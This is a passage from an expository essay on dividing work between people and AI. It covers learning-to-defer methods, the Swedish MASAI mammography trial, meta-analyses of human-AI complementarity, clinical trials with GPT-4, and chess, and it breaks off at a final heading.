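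In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to calculate how far AI is from meeting the requirements of each of about 900 occupations (InvestmentNews, *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks*, 2026). Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap. Any gap calculated from the 2024 ratings would now be too large. The OECD also found large gaps in occupations that involve "responsibility", but higher scores cannot by themselves make AI responsible for anything.

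The table applies the same test to all nine lists.

| List | Claim about ability | How it stands in late 2026 | What does not depend on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Machines adapt poorly outside their given categories | Weakened, though deployed models still seldom learn from new cases | Little, apart from choosing the machine's goals |
| Cummings | Machines see poorly and lack expertise | Overturned for naming objects, unsettled for expert work | Little |
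| Jarrahi | People contribute more under uncertainty | Doubtful for repeated predictions | Choosing which reading of an equivocal situation to act on |
| Shrestha and colleagues | People and AI differ in speed and repeatability | Speed holds, but repeatability depends on the kind of machine | A duty to explain the decision |
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | Machines predict cheaply | Strengthened | Choosing goals |
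| Lubars and Tan | Respondents' beliefs about AI in 2019 | Out of date | Accountability, motivation and values |
| Loaiza and Rigobon | AI fails with little data, far from its data, or with several acceptable outcomes | Weakened | Accountability, integrity and belonging |
| OECD | AI's levels in November 2024 | Out of date | Nothing in the scales |
| Margondai and colleagues | People lead in four areas | Overturned for small unfamiliar puzzles, less clear elsewhere | Accountability and choosing goals |

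### Reasons that do not expire

Some reasons for involving a person remain even when a machine performs better. One is accountability, because a person or organisation has to answer for a decision that harms someone. Another is consent, as when a patient agrees to an operation by a particular surgeon. Some decisions also need legitimacy. A town council has the authority to set a tax because residents elected it, and a model lacks that authority even if it would choose a better rate.

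People may also prefer to do something themselves. Lubars and Tan give the example of an aspiring writer, who would probably get less satisfaction from having a machine do the writing, however good the text. Loaiza and Rigobon (2025) similarly write that work provides identity, status, purpose and community.

Designers can easily mistake an ability claim for one of these reasons. Loaiza and Rigobon imagine a search engine that correctly diagnoses bone cancer and recommends amputating an arm. Almost nobody would act on this without seeing a doctor, having tests and getting a second opinion. Loaiza and Rigobon conclude that trust depends on the process and the relationship rather than the answer. But tests and second opinions also reduce the risk of losing an arm by mistake, so the patient's caution may show only that search engines are often wrong. To separate the two explanations, we would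 have to ask patients who knew that the machine was more accurate than the doctors.

The survey by Lubars and Tan has a similar problem. It drew about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, five for each task in each of two versions. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task, and for almost half the tasks their average preference was at or just above a person leading with AI assisting. Of the four factors, trust had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate. But the measure of trust includes the belief that AI can do the task reliably, and that belief should change as AI improves. Respondents were also less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity, which Lubars and Tan had included as considerations because they were thought harder for machines.

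Neither motivation nor risk, which included the need to hold someone accountable, correlated with delegation to a statistically significant degree after the researchers corrected for testing many factors. Accountability may still be important, but deciding who must answer for a decision doesn't settle who should do the work behind it. Respondents may have assumed that someone can answer for work a machine does, as a factory owner answers for what the machinery produces.

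Preferences also differ between people. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among respondents was 0.06 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most. A company that adopts the average preference as its rule will therefore override many people's preferences. It should also ask again every few years.

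### Do these reasons protect poor work?

A designer might object that such reasons can protect people who do the job badly. Suppose recruiters overlook 30% of suitable applicants and a model overlooks 15%. If the company keeps the recruiters because "a person must be accountable", it overlooks twice as many suitable applicants as it would with the model, and no test result can change the policy.

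Studies of human oversight give this objection some support. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies required. The policies could therefore make a flawed system look legitimate and give the public a false sense of security. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a better AI tool read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

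A person who is kept in the process to be accountable should still be tested. Margondai and colleagues propose stating oversight requirements as measurable standards, such as the share of errors that reviewers detect, instead of requiring only that a human be present. An employer could add 20 CVs with deliberately wrong software assessments to those a recruiter reviews, and count how many the recruiter corrects. A recruiter who corrects only four needs more time, better information or training, or a different role. The employer could also let the software sort the CVs and hold a manager accountable for the results, with the power to change or stop the software.

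The reply works well for accountability but less well for preference, because preferring a human can be reasonable even when the human performs worse. It matters who bears the risk of error. A patient who chooses a less accurate human doctor accepts that risk for herself, whereas an employer who prefers human recruiters passes much of it on to applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected.

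### Shortlisting job applicants

Suppose a company has 300 applicants for a trainee accounting job and can interview ten. Its software rejects anyone with a school grade average below 4.15. One applicant has a 4.2, went to a private school and attended summer camps at Harvard. Another has a 4.1, went to a public school in inner Chicago and worked at weekends to help his mother, who was raising the family alone and had two jobs. Loaiza and Rigobon use two students like these to argue that grades are not the same as talent.

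Cummings would treat the cutoff as a rule, which software could apply if the company had tested it well. The software would then reject the 4.1 applicant before any person saw his application. It would summarize and filter the remaining applications, and an experienced recruiter would decide about applicants with unusual careers. If the cutoff predicted job performance poorly, people would also need to supervise the first stage.

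Under the EPOCH list, a person would make the choice from the start. Loaiza and Rigobon argue that there are too few comparable cases for a model to learn how much the second applicant's circumstances matter. They add that a person who believes in equal opportunity may rightly choose the second applicant even if the statistics favor the first.

Lubars and Tan would ask people what they want. If the answers resembled those in their survey, the recruiter would lead and the software would make suggestions. But they surveyed people who would either do a task themselves or delegate it. This decision also affects the applicants, who might well prefer a consistent program to a hurried recruiter.

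| Question | Cummings | Loaiza and Rigobon | Lubars and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the grade cutoff? | Software, if the rule is well tested | A person, who looks behind the grade | Probably a person, with suggestions from software |
| Who decides unusual cases? | An experienced recruiter, with help from software | A person | Whoever people prefer |
| What would justify giving software more of the work? | Less uncertainty and better-tested rules | Nothing, for the final choice | Greater trust in the software |

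The economists' distinction helps to explain the disagreement. Whether the 4.1 applicant would make the better accountant is a prediction, and statistical formulas have usually done at least as well as professionals at predicting how people will turn out. The recruiter should have to show better results than the formula before taking over this part of the decision. That is hard to test, because the company never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. It could learn more by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cutoff.

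The company has to decide how much to favor someone who has overcome more, whatever the software can do, because that is a question of values. It could set a weight for hardship and have the software apply it to all 300 applications. That would treat applicants more consistently than a tired recruiter might, but it would miss any hardship the company had not thought to include. Applicants would still need a way to explain an unusual situation to someone with the authority to make an exception.

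## Assigning single cases instead of whole functions

A company that lets software sort ordinary job applications and leaves the unusual ones to a recruiter has to define "unusual" in advance. It could instead estimate, for each application as it arrives, whether the recruiter or the software is more likely to be right, and assign the application accordingly. Passing a single case between a person and a machine is called deferral.

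A machine should defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking. For a case *x*, the condition is

*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) > *c*.

Here *q*(*x*) is the chance that the person is right, *p*(*x*) is the chance that the machine's best answer is right, and *c* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, *c* is 0.05. A machine that is 85% likely to be right should then keep a case if the person is 88% likely to be right, and defer it if the person is 95% likely to be right.

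### A thousand cases

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a person gets 850. Under a fixed list, the machine would perform the whole function. But the person does better on the 200 hard cases, getting 80% right compared with the machine's 60%. On the 800 easy cases, the machine gets 97.5% right and the person 86.25%.

| Arrangement | Hard cases right | Easy cases right | Total right |
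|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Person alone | 160 | 690 | 850 |
| Software defers exactly the 200 hard cases | 160 | 780 | 940 |
| Software defers 100 hard and 100 easy cases | 140 | about 769 | about 909 |
| Software defers 200 cases at random | 128 | 762 | 890 |

Perfect deferral adds 40 correct answers. Most of that gain disappears if the software defers only half the hard cases and also defers 100 easy ones. Each deferred hard case adds 0.2 correct answers on average, and each deferred easy case loses about 0.11, so deferral helps only if more than 36% of the deferred cases are hard. Random deferral does worse than the machine alone because only 20% of the cases it defers are hard, on average.

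The person reviews 200 cases in all three deferral arrangements, so the total cost of review is the same. Preventing one error takes five reviews with perfect deferral and about 23 with imperfect deferral. At $5 a review, perfect deferral saves money if an error costs more than $25, while imperfect deferral does so only if an error costs more than about $114.

### How a model learns to defer

An older method, rejection learning, has the machine hand a person every case for which its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores the person's weaknesses. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas that have no pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train the model to reduce the errors of the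 whole system, including those the person makes.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the cost of one case as

(1 − *r*) × *u* + *r* × (*v* + *c*).

The deferral decision *r* is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the machine. The number *u* is 1 if the machine's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, *v* is the same for the person, and *c* is the cost of asking the person. Developers look for the model and deferral rule with the lowest average cost over past cases. They need the right answer and the person's answer for each of those cases. Madras and colleagues use an objective with the same structure, but their *u* and *v* depend on how much probability each party gave to the right answer. They also showed that if the person's loss were the same on every case, learning to defer would reduce to rejection learning.

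This cost is hard to minimise directly. A small change to the model's numbers usually leaves every answer as it was, so the training procedure can't tell which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. They give the network one extra output, "ask the person", beside its possible answers. The network converts its scores into shares *P* that add up to 1, and training minimises

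−log *P*(right answer) − (1 − *v*) × log *P*(ask),

leaving aside the cost of asking. If the person got the case wrong, *v* is 1, the second term disappears and training proceeds as usual. If the person got it right, a larger share for "ask" also lowers the loss.

Minimizing the substitute loss leads to the right rule, which is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each answer's share is proportional to its probability of being correct, and the share of "ask" is proportional to the person's chance of being right. Suppose an X-ray has a 60% chance of showing pneumonia and a 40% chance of not showing it, and the radiologist is right on 80% of such X-rays. These add up to 1.8, so the shares are 33% for pneumonia, 22% for no pneumonia and 44% for "ask". "Ask" has the largest share, so the machine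 defers.

A simpler approach is to train a classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training did better when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the categories, the jointly trained system reached 70% accuracy and the separate models reached 62%. In another test, with a simulated average human annotator who was right on 95.2% of images, the jointly trained system reached 96.3%, while the separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

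Deferral can also change who suffers from the errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on tweets, with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on others. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English, and the moderator's was 3 points higher. When they combined the two by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. A company therefore has to check the combined system for bias, even if it has already checked the parts.

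Much of the work since 2025 deals with conditions that the early versions left out, such as having several people to choose from. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that earlier training losses lacked a guarantee that matters for models of limited size, namely that training will find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule if one is available. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites versions that consult several experts on one case or handle missing expert answers in the training data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers settings where the available experts change over time.

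Most companies that use large language models can't retrain them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, suited to these models, which leaves the model as it is and learns only the deferral rule while the system is in use. The system can measure confidence by having the model answer the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. It then learns from human reviews how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

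### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested using software to decide how many radiologists would read each one. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the score, and for the higher scores the software marked suspicious areas on the image.

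Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that the trial took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a similar reduction in reading workload of 44.2%.

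Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The ratio was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had not established whether the difference was due to chance.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse than standard reading. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening met that criterion.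 In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University described the result, 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group, so it rises with every extra cancer found, even one that would never have caused trouble. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the rest would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding those early can help a woman. Others may have grown too slowly ever to do harm, so treating them would not help.

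MASAI is a cautious form of deferral, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the software never cleared a woman by itself. The trial is good evidence that a risk score can show which mammograms are worth a second reading, but it doesn't show that case-by-case assignment works better than a fixed division. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of a fixed division in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists on every mammogram and the pair found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. MASAI's results also don't separate the effect of sending cases to one or two readers from the effect of the marks on the images.

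### Who should do the delegating

In MASAI the software assigned the cases. A person could instead keep some cases and hand the rest to the machine. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in image classification. When the AI delegated images to people, the combination did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was better than the people on average. People gained nothing from delegating images to the AI.

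The participants followed a sensible strategy and did not avoid the AI, but they misjudged which images they would get right themselves, so they handed over the wrong ones. In this experiment, the AI's confidence was a better guide than their own judgment. The result may not apply to language models, whose stated confidence has often been unreliable.

A third arrangement avoids the problem by having the machine narrow the options and the person choose among them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible in a grid of 100. At each step they put out one burning tile, and the fire spread at random from the others.

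An AI trained on the game rated every burning tile on a scale from 0 to 1. After a small random adjustment, the system let the player choose only among tiles rated within ε of the best one. With ε at 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε near 0 there was usually only one option. The researchers tried 45 values of ε in 16,000 games.

Players did best with ε at about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than players without help and about 2% better than the AI alone. The 2% is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of many settings from the same games. Still, players beat the AI at several settings, and they did not have to judge when to trust it.

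The AI and the players saw the same map, so the players contributed something even without extra information. A doctor who has spoken to the patient might contribute more. But narrowing the options is also riskier in a hospital, because a doctor can't choose the right treatment if the software has removed it. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy task and serious uses would need safeguards.

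### When deferral goes wrong

Deferral fails most obviously when the machine is confident and wrong, because nobody then looks at the case. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined what would have happened if radiologists had skipped all mammograms with risk scores from 1 to 5. They would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening. Of the 305 interval cancers, 74 also had low scores. The radiologists had already missed those, so skipping the images would not have lost them, but deferral based on the score would not have caught them either.

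Confident errors can also go undetected, because the system gets feedback on an answer only when a person reviews it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple system may stop sending such answers for review, even if most later ones are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. For a system that will handle 50,000 questions, their formula estimates accuracy of at least 7% after five right answers out of five, and at least 88% after 100 out of 100. The system therefore sends many cases for review at first.

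Even this method assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Unfamiliar cases break that assumption. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the old reviews may be a poor guide to the software's accuracy on the new images, and the software may still score them with its usual confidence. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the images the software would have kept, and increase the sample after any change in equipment or patients. Staff should also be able to take a case back from the machine, since they may know something about the patient that the software cannot use.

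The person's accuracy can change too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Mou et al. trained a deferral model that accounts for how far into a session the person is and whether their recent answers were right. In tests with annotators simulated from real annotators' records, it raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points over a model that ignored time. The largest gain, from 90.4% to 93.7%, was for an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session.

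Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, though that information became more useful when the person had an unusually bad spell. The model receives the person's results only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that employers could misuse such records to monitor individual workers.

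Drift over a session or a week differs from the lasting loss of skill that Fitts and colleagues expected in pilots who rely on an autopilot. A radiologist who reads 44% fewer mammograms gets less practice, but MASAI enrolled women for less than two years, which is a short time for skills to fade. If the person gets worse, a deferral model that adapts to the change will send them fewer cases, leaving them even less practice.

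Finally, reviewers can have too much to do. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the cost of a deferral includes the delay it adds for later cases. The system defers an answer if its chance of being right is below

τ = 1 − *M*/*E*,

where *M* is the full cost of one more deferral and *E* is the cost of an error. If an error costs $100 and a deferral costs $10 when nobody is waiting, the threshold is 90%. If the queue adds $20 in delays, the threshold falls to 70%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gets a human review at a quiet time but not at a busy one.

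Delays build up quickly. If the reviewers can finish at most one case per period, and do so with probability μ, clearing a queue of *b* cases costs on average

*k* × *b*(*b* + 1)/(2μ),

where *k* is the cost of keeping one case waiting for one period. Doubling the queue from 10 cases to 20 nearly quadruples this cost. In tests on medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when reviewers finished each question before the next arrived, but it was costly when they fell behind.

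Lowering the threshold at busy times may be the cheapest policy, but then whether a patient's case gets a human review depends partly on how many other patients came that day. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs more reviewers at busy times, because changing the threshold only decides which cases go without a review. Saketos and colleagues also assume that reviewers are always right, whereas people with a long queue may hurry and make more mistakes.

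## When a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

Deferral gives each case to one party, but in many workplaces both work on the same case, as when a doctor reads a model's suggestion and then decides. Complementarity means that the person and the machine together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the machine helps the person. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 75% to 85% with help from a model that reaches 90% alone, the model has helped the doctor, but the patients would have done better with the model's answers.

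### The ceiling and how to reach it

Suppose a machine is right on 90% of cases and a person on 85%, and the final answer is always one of their two answers. The final answer can be right only when at least one of them is right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 15% = 1.5% of cases, so their combined accuracy can be at most 98.5%. If the person also misses every case the machine misses, their combined accuracy can be at most 90%, which the machine achieves alone.

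The same two averages fit both situations, so a designer can't tell from a capability list which one applies. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that research has mostly compared the accuracy of people and language models, with less attention to whether they make the same errors. The ceiling also has an exception, because a person and a machine may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

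A person and a machine can get near the ceiling only if someone recognizes which answer is right when they disagree. The table covers yes-or-no questions with independent errors. Its last column gives the share of disagreements that must be resolved correctly just to match the better of the two working alone.

| Machine alone | Person alone | Ceiling | Cases of disagreement | Disagreements to settle correctly |
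|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 97% | 29% | 59% |
| 90% | 85% | 98.5% | 22% | 61% |
| 95% | 85% | 99.25% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 99% | 85% | 99.85% | 15.7% | 95% |

When the machine is 90% accurate, settling each disagreement by coin toss gives 87.5% accuracy, which is worse than always taking the machine's answer. When the machine is 99% accurate, the person has to settle 95% of disagreements correctly just to match it, and even perfect choices would add less than one percentage point.

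Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, avoided the problem of human choice by using a statistical model to combine the answers. People and image classifiers labeled 4,800 photographs with varying amounts of visual noise added. The model used each party's confidence and estimated how strongly their scores were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person and a machine therefore usually made a better pair than two of the same kind, though a person paired with one weak classifier did not always do better than two people.

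Their formula shows why both correlation and relative ability matter. Let *h* and *m* measure how strongly the person's and the machine's scores favor the right label, relative to the random variation in those scores, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The strength of the pair is

√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)].

If the person and the machine each have strength 1, the pair has strength 1.20 when the correlation ρ is 0.4 and 1.08 when it is 0.7. If the machine has strength 2 and the person 1, the pair has strength 2.01 at a correlation of 0.4, barely more than the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.5 the pair has strength exactly 2, so the person adds nothing even with perfect weighting.

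According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identified two reasons a person's errors differ from a machine's: they have different information, or they have different abilities. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient has information that is unavailable to software that is given only the X-ray.

Combining human and machine answers may not improve accuracy even when the potential gain is large. In one 717-item dataset from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model was right 53.4% of the time and unassisted people 46.1%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 70.4%. The best rule tested for choosing between them reached 53.2%, no better than the model alone.

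### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

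| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
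| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. One experiment in the collection had both outcomes, using the same screen layout and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, which is the most the pair could have scored by choosing between their answers.

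Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation could account for part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who changes a few answers on good advice does a little better than they would alone. If the person was already better than the machine, that small gain is enough for the pair to beat both, but a weaker person may still fall well short of the machine.

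The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. The researchers think creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea for a picture or text and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The average effect in those three was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

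These averages poorly predict results in any particular workplace, because nearly all the variation between results (97.7%) reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Most of the systems were also older classifiers, not language models. The "better party" is known only after the test, so a lucky score by either party makes the standard slightly too hard to beat.

Newer systems show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrank this effect to −0.20.

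AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the figures for this update. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step, and a second AI disagreed with 17% of the decisions on full papers, in cases where it couldn't get the text. The result is less reliable than a review by independent human readers would be, although it agrees with the earlier result and uses almost entirely different studies.

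### Why physicians and radiologists fell short

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored each part of the answer without knowing which group it came from.

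Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored far higher if they had copied its answers, so wholesale over-reliance can't explain the result. They may have rejected good advice or never received it. A researcher had refined the instructions given to GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas many of the physicians had little experience with it. Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. People had also selected and summarized the facts of each case beforehand, so the 92% score doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would question a patient.

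In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (latest version 2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues could look more closely at what went wrong. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

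The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history did, so the radiologists could contribute information that the AI lacked. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was already confident.

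Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose the odds of disease are even, and a shadow on the X-ray makes disease three times as likely as no disease. The radiologist and the AI both see the shadow. Counting it twice gives odds of nine to one, or 90%, instead of the correct three to one, or 75%. In their model, underweighting the AI only wastes some of its benefit, but double counting can make a radiologist do worse than one without AI.

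Other radiologists have made the opposite error of following bad advice. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which readers' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20 and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Because people can follow bad advice as well as reject good advice, telling them to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, will correct one error while making the other worse.

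### Newer trials and trained users

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, redesigned the way physicians and AI worked together, which had failed in the trial by Goh and colleagues. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and comment on each point. Seventy physicians took part. The AI gave its opinion before the physician in one group and after the physician in the other.

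Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used conventional references. When the AI went second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first workflow clearly helped the physicians, but they still did not outperform the AI alone, which scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its summary. The difference between the AI alone and either AI-assisted group was not statistically significant.

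In the transcripts, the AI's supposedly independent assessment also appeared to lean towards the physician's when it had already received the physician's answers. If so, comparing the two assessments was less useful, because agreement means less when one opinion has influenced the other.

Some trials have found complementarity. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than students alone or the model alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a similar result for deciding how much stock to order. A conventional program made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The last arrangement scored 0.534 on average, about 10% better than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two. The experiment used only three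 sets of demand figures, so it is unclear how widely the gain would hold.

Other trials have found that a model helps physicians, without showing that the two together outperform either one alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. They usually caught these, and assessments made with the model had fewer errors overall, but the study did not directly test the model alone.

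The evidence is mixed on whether training users helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI after training in how it works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled when the model's advice was wrong. Newer models and better workflows have made it easier for people with AI to outperform people alone, but only some of the trials that could detect complementarity have found it.

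### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that eventually outplayed them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month before. The match with computers ended 3–3, perhaps because they helped both players avoid the tactical mistakes that Kasparov was so good at exploiting.

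In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with strong machines entered, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. Kasparov later attributed their success to their method of directing the programs towards positions that needed deeper study and weighing the programs' recommendations against each other. In the terms of the table above, they were good at settling disagreements, although they could not have found the best moves unaided.

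Chess programs of that time calculated short sequences almost perfectly but still sometimes misjudged slow plans or blocked positions, and a person could notice these weaknesses. The freestyle example became a popular argument that people would work with machines rather than lose to them, and in 2017 Collins said that it "now seems to be everywhere".

In 2006 a commercial chess program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Stockfish itself added a learned network for judging positions in 2020. These advances removed much of the advantage people had in long-term judgment, so a person who overrules a modern program is far more likely to make a mistake than to correct one.

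Large freestyle tournaments became rare, so it is harder to establish whether people now add nothing or make the programs worse. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the main international federation allows computers, offers some indirect evidence. Nearly all top-level games are now drawn, which fits the view that people add very little. But when careful play by both sides leads to a draw, a small human contribution would not show in the results.

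*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a general account that matches this history. The combination can beat both the person and the machine only if the machine becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. As the two rely more on the same information, the combination is best over a narrower range of machine ability. In chess they share all the information, since everything relevant is on the board. A physician may keep an advantage for longer, because a model cannot use an observation that nobody has recorded.

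### Should people withdraw where machines lead?

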